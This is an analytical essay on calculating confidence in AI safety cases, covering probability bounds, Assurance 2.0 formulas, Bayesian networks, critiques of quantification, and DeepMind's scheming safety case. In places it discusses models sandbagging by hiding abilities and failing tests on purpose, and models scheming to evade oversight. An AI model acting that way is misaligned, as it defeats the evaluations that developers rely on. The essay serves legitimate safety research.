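Some conclusions can hold even if several of their premises are false. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, use a telephone survey as an example. Suppose 1,000 people each say they are Democrats, and each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The answers entail that all 1,000 are Democrats, but the probability of that could be zero. The probability that more than 900 are Democrats is at least 80 per cent. That weaker conclusion is false only if at least 100 answers are wrong. On average 20 are wrong, and if 100 or more were wrong over a fifth of the time, the average would be higher than 20. Similarly, a developer whose automatic grader misclassifies one refusal in fifty can conclude very little about whether the model refused every time, but quite a lot about whether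 it refused most of the time.

The survey conclusion would be practically certain if the errors were independent, and Adams and Levine wanted to know how much of people's trust in valid arguments comes from that assumption. A smaller case shows the difference more clearly. Suppose a system has three safeguards, the developer is 90 per cent confident that each one works, and the conclusion is that at least two of them work. The three premises entail it. If nobody knows how the failures are related, doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 15 per cent, because each of the three pairs might fail together 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the doubt is

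0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Adams and Levine regard independence as an empirical assumption, and they call inferences that depend heavily on it "deceptively deductive". This is awkward for the deductive reading. The step from the three safeguards is perfectly valid, so a reviewer who checks only for validity will pass it, yet most of the confidence she is likely to feel comes from a premise that nobody wrote down. If the developer trained all three safeguards against the same collection of attacks, that premise is probably false.

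### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from the 1960s, is about accepting claims because they are probable enough. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose. Someone who accepts every claim that is more than 99 per cent probable therefore accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. Raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. The lottery is an instance of Adams's worst case. Only one of the 1,000 claims can be false, so the uncertainty of the conclusion equals the sum of the claims' uncertainties, 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

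The preface paradox is closer to ordinary life. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each of them, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, though the statements in the book cannot all be true if the preface is. A large safety case is like the book. Suppose it has 100 independent premises, each 99 per cent probable. The probability that all of them are true is

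0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and on average one of them is false.

This is a problem for Rushby's proposal that reviewers accept a claim as a settled fact once the evidence for it passes a threshold. A threshold for each premise does not by itself guarantee any minimum probability for the conclusion. Adams and Levine conclude that when each premise has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability above zero only if the argument uses fewer than 100 premises or is arranged so that the conclusion does not need them all.

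One remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of premises grows. To keep the total doubt about 100 premises below 5 per cent, a reviewer would accept only premises with less than 0.05 per cent doubt. This works in principle, but I doubt any reviewer can tell 99.95 per cent confidence from 99. Requiring an indefeasible case does not remove the problem either. A reviewer may be unable to think of anything that would overturn any particular premise and still know, from other long documents, that one of them is probably wrong.

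Bloomfield and Rushby's practice is better than using the threshold alone. They use acceptance to check the logic and calculate confidence separately, so that nobody forgets the remaining doubts when a claim is accepted. But the confidence figure then has to count in the decision, at least for a long argument, because a conclusion can be accepted even when it is more likely false than true.

### One step on both readings

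The deductive and graded readings agree about how probable a conclusion is, as a single step shows. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in a subclaim p and thinks that, if p is true, the parent claim c is 90 per cent probable. On the graded reading,

P(c) = P(p) × P(c | p) + P(not-p) × P(c | not-p) ≥ 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

On the deductive reading, the developer adds the premise "if p then c". In the simple logic of Assurance 2.0, a conditional like this is false only when p is true and c is false, so its probability is

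1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905

The step is now valid, and Adams's result gives

P(c) ≥ 0.95 + 0.905 − 1 = 0.855

The match does not depend on the numbers. For any p and c,

P(p) + [1 − P(p) × (1 − P(c | p))] − 1 = P(p) × P(c | p)

The doubts add up exactly because the two premises cannot both be false. The conditional is false only in cases where p is true.

The probability of c also has an upper limit. In *Deductive Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Politzer finds such limits by picturing a water tank with a movable partition. Here the partition sets aside 95 per cent of the tank for the cases in which p is true, and water, which represents the cases in which c is true, fills 90 per cent of that compartment. The smaller compartment could be anywhere from empty to full, so the probability of c lies between 85.5 and 90.5 per cent.

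If the reviewer's number for the step is her estimate of how probable c is given p, she should multiply it by the probability of p, but if it is her estimate of how probable the conditional is, she should add the doubts, because the conditional is not independent of p. The wrong method makes little difference in this example (0.95 × 0.905 is 0.86), but the conditional can be misleadingly probable when p is improbable. If p has a probability of only 20 per cent and would make c impossible, "if p then c" is still 80 per cent probable, because p is probably false. It is therefore safer to ask an expert how likely c is, given p.

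The remaining disagreement is mainly about what happens after the estimate. With a threshold of 90 per cent, both premises of the deductive version pass, and the reviewer then treats c as settled, although its probability may be as low as 85.5 per cent. A reviewer on the graded reading carries the 85.5 per cent forward. The difference comes from rounding the premises up to certainty, which a reviewer could refuse to do while still requiring each step to be valid.

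People also disagree about how much confidence to assign to an acknowledged gap in an argument. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby described a strict approach that assigns zero confidence to any claim resting on an inductive step, though their software lets assessors enter a higher figure by hand. Zero is a reasonable warning while the developer is still working on the case, but it is wrong as an estimate here because the missing conditional has a probability of 90.5 per cent.

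In *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* (1996), Kyburg showed that we can in principle make an argument valid by moving all its uncertainty into the premises. He argued against doing so, partly because people do not argue that way. For a safety case, that objection is no stronger than Govier's. But moving the uncertainty does not reduce it, so validity alone is no reason for more confidence. A developer who adds a conditional and gets a higher figure than before has changed an estimate somewhere.

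### Evidence that helps a subclaim and hurts its parent

If the premises of a valid argument are highly probable, the conclusion is too, though some probability may be lost when there are several premises. But evidence that raises the probability of a premise may not raise the probability of the conclusion. Hempel thought that evidence for a claim is also evidence for anything the claim entails, a principle he called the special consequence condition. This condition holds if confirmation means high probability but fails if it means raised probability.

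Evidence can support a claim while sharply lowering the probability of something the claim entails. For example, learning that a card drawn at random from a standard pack is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If the card is the ace of spades, then it is either the ace of spades or a red card. But the probability that it is either the ace of spades or a red card falls from 27 in 52 to 1 in 26.

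The same thing can happen in a safety case. Suppose a reviewer thinks it 50 per cent likely that a model lacks a dangerous ability, 40 per cent likely that it has the ability and good safeguards, and 10 per cent likely that it has the ability and no safeguards. The model is safe in either of the first two situations, so she is 90 per cent confident that it is safe. She then learns that the developer has released it with no safeguards at all. She would expect that of half the models that lack the ability, since they need no safeguards. Her confidence that the model lacks the ability becomes

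(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.71

The discovery raises her confidence in the inability subclaim from 50 to 71 per cent. Although that subclaim entails that the model is safe, her confidence that the model is safe falls from 90 to 71 per cent.

A developer who reports that a test strongly confirmed a subclaim has therefore not shown that the test supports the top-level claim. That requires comparing the probability of the top-level claim with and without the test. Bloomfield and Rushby's practice is consistent with this, since they use confirmation measures only to judge evidence for the lowest claims and pass the resulting probability upwards instead of the measure. Their advice to find evidence for each part of a compound claim helps with cases like the ace of hearts, but it would not have caught the problem in this case, because the subclaim has only one part.

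### Four patterns of support

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument and hardly depend on how the argument works. In their new method, reviewers must still first judge the argument sound, which requires accepting every subclaim. They then assess how much of the doubt about the parent claim the subclaims together remove, which depends on how the subclaims are related.

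The limits they use are known as the Fréchet bounds. For any two claims A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

except that no probability goes below 0 or above 1. The lower limit for "A and B" is Adams's result for two premises.

Subclaims are diverse if they support the parent claim in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence in the claim, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. The claim is in doubt only if both methods fail. Assuming the methods fail independently, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the two doubts (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005), which gives 99.5 per cent confidence. They then multiply this by their confidence in the sideclaim that the methods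 are diverse and independent. If that is 90 per cent, the result is just under 90 per cent.

That last figure is too low, since testing alone gave 95 per cent. If the methods turn out not to be diverse, the static analysis may add nothing, but the testing still supports 95 per cent. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent.

The 99.5 per cent figure is wrong in the other direction, for a different reason. Bloomfield and Rushby take each figure to be a posterior, so each already includes the assessor's prior confidence, and multiplying the doubts counts that confidence twice. Suppose she began 80 per cent confident, at odds of 4 to 1. To bring her to 95 per cent, the testing must have had a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and to bring her to 90 per cent, the static analysis must have had one of 2.25. If the results are independent both when the claim is true and when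 it is false, the combined odds are 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43 to 1. That is 97.7 per cent, which leaves more than four times the doubt that the formula gives. The formula is nearly right for someone who started at 50 per cent.

One subclaim may instead be contained in another, meaning that it removes only doubts the other has already removed. The combined confidence is then just the confidence in the stronger subclaim. Two sets of hacking exercises drawn from the same public collection might be an example. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this pattern except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence. The limit can be far below the figure for diverse subclaims. If confidence in each of two subclaims is 49 per cent, multiplying the doubts gives 74 per cent, but the true value could be anything from 49 to 98 per cent.

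Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate share of the possibilities, such as different operating conditions. Confidence in the claim they support is the average of the confidence in each subclaim, weighted by the size of its share.

In a cumulative argument, each subclaim builds on the ones before, and the probabilities multiply as a chain:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

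Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day claim in this group. The developer can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack, and shuts the model down only after the revision. Barrett and colleagues' figures for the three subclaims were 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which multiply to just under 22 per cent. Their 17 per cent also included the sideclaim about delays. Bloomfield and Rushby call the product exact because the subclaims are already worded as conditional on the earlier stages. It is the exact probability that all three stages go to plan, but the model could still be offline in time if one of them did not.

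The table shows the result of applying each formula to the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The last column describes what each result is the probability of.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8 − 2 | 0.55 | All three are true, in the worst case |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All three are true, if independent |
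| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All three are true, with the dependence stated |
| Simple average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | The one that applies is true, if each is equally likely to apply |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | The one that applies is true, with unequal chances |
| Contained | Largest of the three | 0.9 | At least one is true, in the worst case |
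| Diverse | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | At least one is true, if independent |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print the weighted sum with two of the values exchanged, which would give 0.86. Their result of 0.865 belongs to the order shown here.)

The remaining doubt ranges from 45 per cent down to 0.3 per cent, a factor of 150, on the same evidence, because the methods calculate different probabilities. Depending on the method, the result is the probability that all the subclaims are true, that the relevant one is true, or that at least one is true. A reviewer can usually tell which she needs by supposing that one subclaim is false and asking whether the others would still establish the parent claim. If they would not, only the top three rows are candidates, and the result cannot exceed 0.8, because the probability that all three subclaims are true cannot be higher than the probability of the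 least likely one.

Pressure to report a high figure tempts developers to call the subclaims diverse. The choice of formula is a claim about the system, so it needs evidence like any other sideclaim.

### Averaging over hazards

Hazards are where the choice of formula is easiest to get wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system with two hazards, which they divide into three cases: hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both together. They assign 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk to the three cases, and confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent to the subclaims about them. The weighted average is

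0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.905

and a sideclaim at 99 per cent, that the three cases are separate and complete, brings it to 89.6 per cent.

The weighted average is correct if exactly one of the cases will arise, the weights are the chances of each, and the parent claim is that the system will handle whichever case arises. The claim that a model will refuse the next harmful request it receives could have this form. The request will be in English, another common language or a rare one, and the developer can weight her confidence that the model will refuse in each case by how often that case occurs.

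But most top-level safety claims do not have this form. If the claim is that the system has no unacceptable hazard, all three subclaims have to be true. A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks but gives full instructions for a biological weapon still has an unacceptable hazard. The probability that all three subclaims are true is 68.4 per cent if they are independent, and between 65 and 80 per cent however they are related, so the average of 90.5 per cent cannot be correct.

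Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that reviewers check soundness first and would reject an argument with a really weak subclaim. They give this reply to critics' counterexamples to other confidence formulas. The reply fails when an argument has many moderately strong subclaims. With 20 hazards and 95 per cent confidence that the developer has dealt with each, every subclaim passes a 90 per cent threshold and the average is 95 per cent. If the doubts are independent, the probability that the developer has dealt with all 20 is about 36 per cent.

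The weighted average can also be read as the share of the original doubt about the parent claim that the subclaims have removed, which is the quantity that the confirmation measure z expresses. Bloomfield and Rushby draw the doubts about the parent claim as a rectangle and the doubts that each subclaim removes as a shape inside it. The reading holds if the rectangle contains every way the system could be unsafe and these ways do not overlap. The share of doubt removed is useful to know, but it is not the same as confidence. A reviewer who started 80 per cent confident and has since removed 90.5 per cent of her doubt is now about 98 per cent confident. The share removed would equal her confidence only if she had started with none.

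Even Bloomfield and Rushby average confidences where they should not. Their argument for a program's correctness has three subclaims: the specification is correct, the test oracle is correct, and the program passed its tests. Their confidences in these are 99, 92 and 97 per cent, and they take the mean, 96 per cent. But the argument needs all three subclaims, which are not alternative circumstances that could be averaged. A wrong oracle undermines the test results, and a wrong specification undermines both the oracle and the results. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 88 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the dependencies here are too complex for the simple method, and go on to use a Bayesian network.

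### When a Bayesian network is needed

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it directly depends on, and software calculates other probabilities from these tables. Rushby's model of the test oracle, in which one faulty specification could make both the program and the test wrong, was a small Bayesian network.

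Separate subclaims can be false because of a shared cause. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby gave the example of a computer that must keep its tasks separate in both time and memory. These are two subclaims, but the same operating system kernel may enforce both, so one bug could make both false. Barrett and colleagues see a similar problem in the cyber fragment, where monitoring, revision and shutdown may all depend on the same budget and staff.

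The earlier example of a model that might hide an ability shows how much a shared cause can matter. The reviewer assumed that one in ten models with the ability would hide it and pass every test, that the other nine would each pass 5 per cent of the time, and that models without the ability would pass 95 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, one pass raised her confidence that the model lacks the ability from 80 to about 96 per cent. The model then passes a second test, made by a different team.

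If she treats the two results as independent evidence, she squares the chance that a model with the ability passes one test, which was 14.5 per cent:

0.145² ≈ 0.021, so her confidence rises to about 99.4 per cent

In a network, she would draw arrows to both test results from the model's ability and from its concealment. If it has the ability and hides it, it passes both tests for the same reason:

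0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 1² ≈ 0.102, so her confidence rises only to about 97.2 per cent

The remaining doubt is nearly five times as large as in the simpler calculation. Running the second test with a different team, tasks and software would not change this, because none of these changes would affect a model that recognises tests and fails them on purpose.

Software cannot derive such a network from the safety case, because the argument does not record what causes what. Someone who knows the system has to draw the arrows. The number of probabilities also grows quickly with the number of components. Without simplifying assumptions, a full description of seven true-or-false components takes 127 probabilities, and experts would be guessing at most of them.

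Bloomfield and Rushby therefore keep the simple formulas as the default and use a network only for steps whose subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. They also suggest testing whether the different assumptions about dependence change the answer much. This order makes sense because a network is unnecessary if the cautious limit is already high enough for the decision. If the figure is too low even when the subclaims are assumed to be independent, the first step is to look for better evidence. The case for a network is strongest when only the figure that assumes independence is high enough, because the decision then depends on how the subclaims are connected.

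## Whether calculated confidence can be trusted

Even with the right formula, a reviewer still needs to know whether its results are accurate. If a method assigns 95 per cent confidence to a large number of safety cases, about 95 per cent of their top-level claims should turn out to be true. Researchers have proposed ways of calculating confidence since the 1990s, and in 2016 two NASA researchers looked for evidence that any of them worked.

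### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) examined all the proposals they could find, twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that represent ignorance separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway recorded the proposers' claims and evidence, then tried to reproduce the proposers' worked example and varied it to see whether the results still made sense. They reused the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misapplying the technique.

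They reproduced ten of the examples, though for one they had to work out what some misprinted equations should have been. For nine of the ten, they found a variation that gave an implausible result.

The commonest fault, in six techniques, was that strong evidence for some claims hid weak evidence for another. One of the six came from Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. In the NASA version of their example, a system has 21 hazards. Engineers have proofs that they eliminated the first 20, each with a support score of 0.8, and other evidence, scoring 0.815, that the last is rare enough. The technique averages these scores and gives the safety of the whole system 0.801. Now suppose someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20. That proof is worthless and its score drops to 0.05, but the score for the whole system hardly moves:

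(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The argument still passes the proposers' informal test, although there is almost no evidence that the engineers dealt with one of the hazards. In another variation, operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows, yet the score is still 0.777.

The result also depends on how the engineers count hazards. If they describe the first 19 as one broad hazard, neither the system nor the evidence changes, but the score falls from 0.765 to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3, or 0.555. (Graydon and Holloway print 0.079, apparently because they went on dividing by 21. With the correct figure the argument would probably still pass, contrary to what they say, but the drop still comes from relabelling alone.)

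The Bayesian network of Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had a different problem, which was that doubt about whether the list of hazards was complete lowered confidence in safety only slightly. In their example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the engineers eliminated both hazards on the list and 85 per cent confident that the list is complete, and the network gives 89.460 per cent confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9 per cent, confidence in safety rose to 89.996 per cent. When they cut it to 0.1 per cent, meaning the assessor was practically certain that the list was incomplete, confidence in safety fell only to 86.404 per cent.

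All three results fit a simple formula:

confidence in safety = 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list)

The network's inputs imply that an incomplete list matters only 4 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the probabilities that somebody entered are at fault. The proposers called one of the tables "very arbitrary".

Another technique rates a hazard log with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether a different person checked the log and whether information about the staff's competence is available. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers who work independently and whose incompetence is well documented. An assessor could truthfully answer yes to both questions about their log, which would then earn a very high rating.

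### How the proposers tested their techniques

Most of the papers offered a single worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical tests among the twelve techniques, and neither compared calculated confidence with what later happened to real systems.

In one study, Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski gave 31 master's students short arguments with fixed ratings for the premises and asked them to rate the conclusions. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a verbal scale. The technique's results differed from the students' answers by 0.7 to 1.1 steps, so it predicted a student's rating about as well as the student's own earlier rating did. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same answers to tune the technique, and the test measured agreement with students, who may have been wrong.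 In the other study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation of a technique and then filled in a survey. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the survey did not test whether it does.

Graydon and Holloway do not conclude that the underlying probability theory is wrong. They accept that a technique with a few absurd results might still beat unaided judgement on average, but say that only experiments or historical studies could show this. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

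The last check would take a long record of outcomes, which frontier AI does not have. Suppose a method assigns 95 per cent confidence to each of a series of independent safety cases, and every system turns out to be safe. If the true success rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, then, it takes about 59 cases without a failure to show that the rate is at least 95 per cent, and about 300 to show that it is at least 99 per cent.

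### Checking soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 that most of the implausible results arise because the other techniques calculate confidence for arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 check soundness first. They would reject the claim about hazard 20 because its proof is worthless, and the claim that the hazard list is complete because they are almost sure it is false. They would calculate confidence only after the developer had repaired the argument. For arguments that pass, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies by the confidence that the hazard list is complete, so the two-hazard system gets 76.5 per cent with the original inputs and 89.9 per cent when the list is almost certainly complete.

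This answers the extreme versions of both counterexamples. But an average can still be far too high when every subclaim passes the threshold, as the earlier example of 20 hazards showed. Bloomfield and Rushby rightly say that putting numbers on claims helps to expose a weak one, but a reviewer would find it in the individual figures, because the average hides it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about counting hazards is less convincing. Averaging two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 per cent gives 72.5 per cent, and splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call the example contrived and say that if a team splits a test campaign into ten parts, each part gives less confidence than the whole campaign did. This is true of evidence, but a developer who has dealt with a broad hazard has dealt with every part of it, so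 confidence about a part cannot be lower than confidence about the whole. It would be better to divide the old subclaim's weight among the ten new ones, which keeps the result at 72.5 per cent.

The reply does not fill the gap in validation. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples, as the earlier proposers did, and write that they hope it will prove valuable in use. Because the method checks soundness first, somebody should also test whether reviewers can reliably tell a sound argument from an unsound one. The students who changed their ratings on a second look are a reason for caution.

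Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, had tried another repair. Their Bayesian network calculates only a lower limit for confidence in the conclusion, leaving out the chance that the conclusion is true despite a false premise. They ran NASA's counterexamples through it, and the results changed as they should. They take this as a strong sign that the calculation is sound. The test shows that the method avoids the known faults, but it was not very severe, because they had studied those faults before designing the method. They leave open how high the figure must be before a system is accepted. One of their ideas is to use the figure for a system already known to be safe as a baseline, which would be hard to do for frontier AI.

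### Ignorance and disbelief

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. A reviewer may be 50 per cent confident in a claim because she has strong evidence on both sides or because she has none. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her leave part of her confidence unassigned to either the claim or its negation.

For example, a laboratory reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The reviewer thinks it 70 per cent likely that the laboratory did the work properly. If it didn't, the report tells her nothing either way. She assigns:

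- 0.7 to "the model lacks the ability"
- 0 to "the model has the ability"
- 0.3 to "either", which is her ignorance

Her belief in a claim is the weight that supports it, and its plausibility is one minus the weight against it. The claim that the model lacks the ability therefore has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. If the remaining 0.3 had instead come from evidence that the model has the ability, belief and plausibility would both be 0.7. An ordinary probability of 70 per cent could describe either situation.

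The main objection is to Dempster's rule for combining sources, which discards the weight on contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can give badly wrong results, and his example carries over to the hacking exercises. Two investigators ask why a model failed the exercises. The first gives 0.99 to a lack of skill and 0.01 to the model holding back on purpose. The second gives 0.99 to broken tools and 0.01 to holding back. Holding back is the only explanation they share, so after scaling, the rule gives it a weight of 1, even though both investigators thought it very unlikely.

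Defenders can answer that each investigator had completely ruled out the other's explanation, so only one explanation was left. But the result depends heavily on how willing experts are to admit ignorance. If each investigator leaves a weight of 0.05 uncommitted and lowers the weight on their main explanation to 0.94, the combined weight on holding back falls from 1 to about 0.01. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. Nešić and colleagues add that the results can become unrealistic when an argument combines many beliefs.

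Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, also splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Unlike Dempster-Shafer theory, it has a direct translation into probability distributions. In its standard form, if a model refuses r harmful requests and complies with s, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose one model has refused all 8 harmful requests in a small test, and another has refused 899 of 998. The opinion that the first model will refuse the next request is 0.8 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. For the second, the figures are 0.899, 0.099 and 0.002. If half the uncertainty counts in favour, both models have a 90 per cent chance of refusing. But more testing could greatly change the estimate for the first model, while the second is already known to comply about a tenth of the time.

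Bloomfield and Rushby object to using one calculation, as subjective logic does, to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. They would first resolve all disbelief by investigating defeaters, and only then calculate. This objection matters mostly to people who use their method. A more general difficulty is that the example works because it starts from counts, and there are no counts behind the claim that executives would withdraw a profitable model. An assessor of that claim has to guess two numbers instead of one. Graydon and Holloway also found that a technique built on subjective logic let strong evidence hide weak evidence, and separating ignorance from disbelief does not prevent this.

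### A panel of language models

All these methods need numerical inputs at the lowest level of the argument. Some industries keep records of how often components fail, but Graydon and Holloway found no comparable data on how well a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. Experts usually estimate these inputs using their own judgement.

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 40 assigned roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had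 stayed steady.

To validate the panel, its forecasts were tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions dated from after the model's training data ended and had known answers. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and, on these questions, better calibrated, meaning that, for example, events given a 70 per cent probability happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. The copies also tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance.

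Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. Seven estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, with the highest for the worry that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation. The panel gave only 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the fine-tuning testers use to bring out its abilities. Over ten runs the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. If the estimates are right, the chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27 per cent, however the defeaters are related, and about 0.03 per cent if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

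There are good reasons not to rely on these figures yet. One hundred questions is a small test of calibration, since the observed frequency in a group of ten forecasts at 50 per cent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30 per cent of the questions resolve as yes, someone who answers "30 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated. The small variation between runs shows that the panel's results are repeatable, but Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence is repeatable too. The panel is also made up of fifty copies of one model, so its members share the same blind spots.

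The bigger problem is that the validation questions were unlike the claims in a safety case. A Metaculus question has a date and a definite answer, but the defeater "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither, and the word "may" makes it almost bound to be true. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might forecast better, but the defeater would be just as hard to score. A more relevant test would use precise claims from safety cases that resolve within weeks, such as whether staff will complete an unannounced shutdown drill within a day.

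### What practitioners do

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), the interview study that found little use of Assurance 2.0, also covered numerical methods in general. The 19 interviewees had worked on real safety or security cases, mostly in industries such as cars, defence and aviation. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. All 19 had relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists.

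Thirteen participants held a negative view of numerical methods. Some doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs, and others expected trouble defending a figure such as 86 per cent to a regulator. One view in the interviews was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people used to trusting numbers in engineering may trust this one too. The amount of work also put people off. One Dempster-Shafer method needs three or four inputs per claim, so an industrial argument with 500 claims would need 1,500 to 2,000.

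This is weak evidence about whether the methods work. The interviewers recruited from their own professional networks, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two who had, one was positive and the other gave no clear opinion. The study does show that AI developers cannot borrow an established practice from older industries. Defeaters had a more visible benefit. One participant's company had already produced safety cases for several releases when it first searched systematically for doubts, and it found about 25 problems it had missed.

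Some researchers have responded by replacing numbers with words. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) proposes Certus, a method in which an assessor might state "very high belief" in a claim and software carries such statements up the argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also preferred words in 2026. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025) goes further and allows only "true", "false" and "uncertain". Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues object in it that a number does not show how it was obtained, so a guess and a measurement look the same once they enter a formula. In their method, a claim with direct evidence counts as true only if the evidence points clearly one way, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from a trusted source and a recognised method.

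Hafver and colleagues illustrate their method with software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The software does as well as human experts using the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. Because nobody knows whether they would, the method classifies the claim that the software matches human inspection as uncertain. That seems right, and it helps the developer decide what to investigate next. But the method has not yet been tested on real cases, and for frontier AI it would probably return "uncertain" for almost every top-level claim. A board choosing between two models would then get the same answer for both, even if one was far more likely to cause harm.

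## What AI evaluations confirm

Most of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that relies almost entirely on evaluations. This case is useful for examining how much support test results can give, because its deductive argument is short, its tests are public, and an outside team reviewed it in detail the following year.

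### A valid argument with two premises

The safety case concerns scheming. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, use the word for an AI system that knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. They argue that such a system would need two abilities to do serious damage. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get round it. Situational awareness is knowledge of itself and its surroundings, together with the ability to use that knowledge in pursuit of a goal. The argument runs:

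- First premise: to cause severe harm, the model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Second premise: the model lacks at least one of the two.
- Conclusion: the model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended.

The first premise implies that a model that could cause severe harm would have both abilities, and the second premise rules out the model having both. The argument is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion comes from doubt about the premises.

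Phuong and colleagues take "top human-level" to mean the 95th percentile of human ability. They reason that a schemer has to understand its situation to choose an effective strategy. They also argue that ordinary workplace oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. An AI system under oversight at least as strong would have to be very stealthy to get past it.

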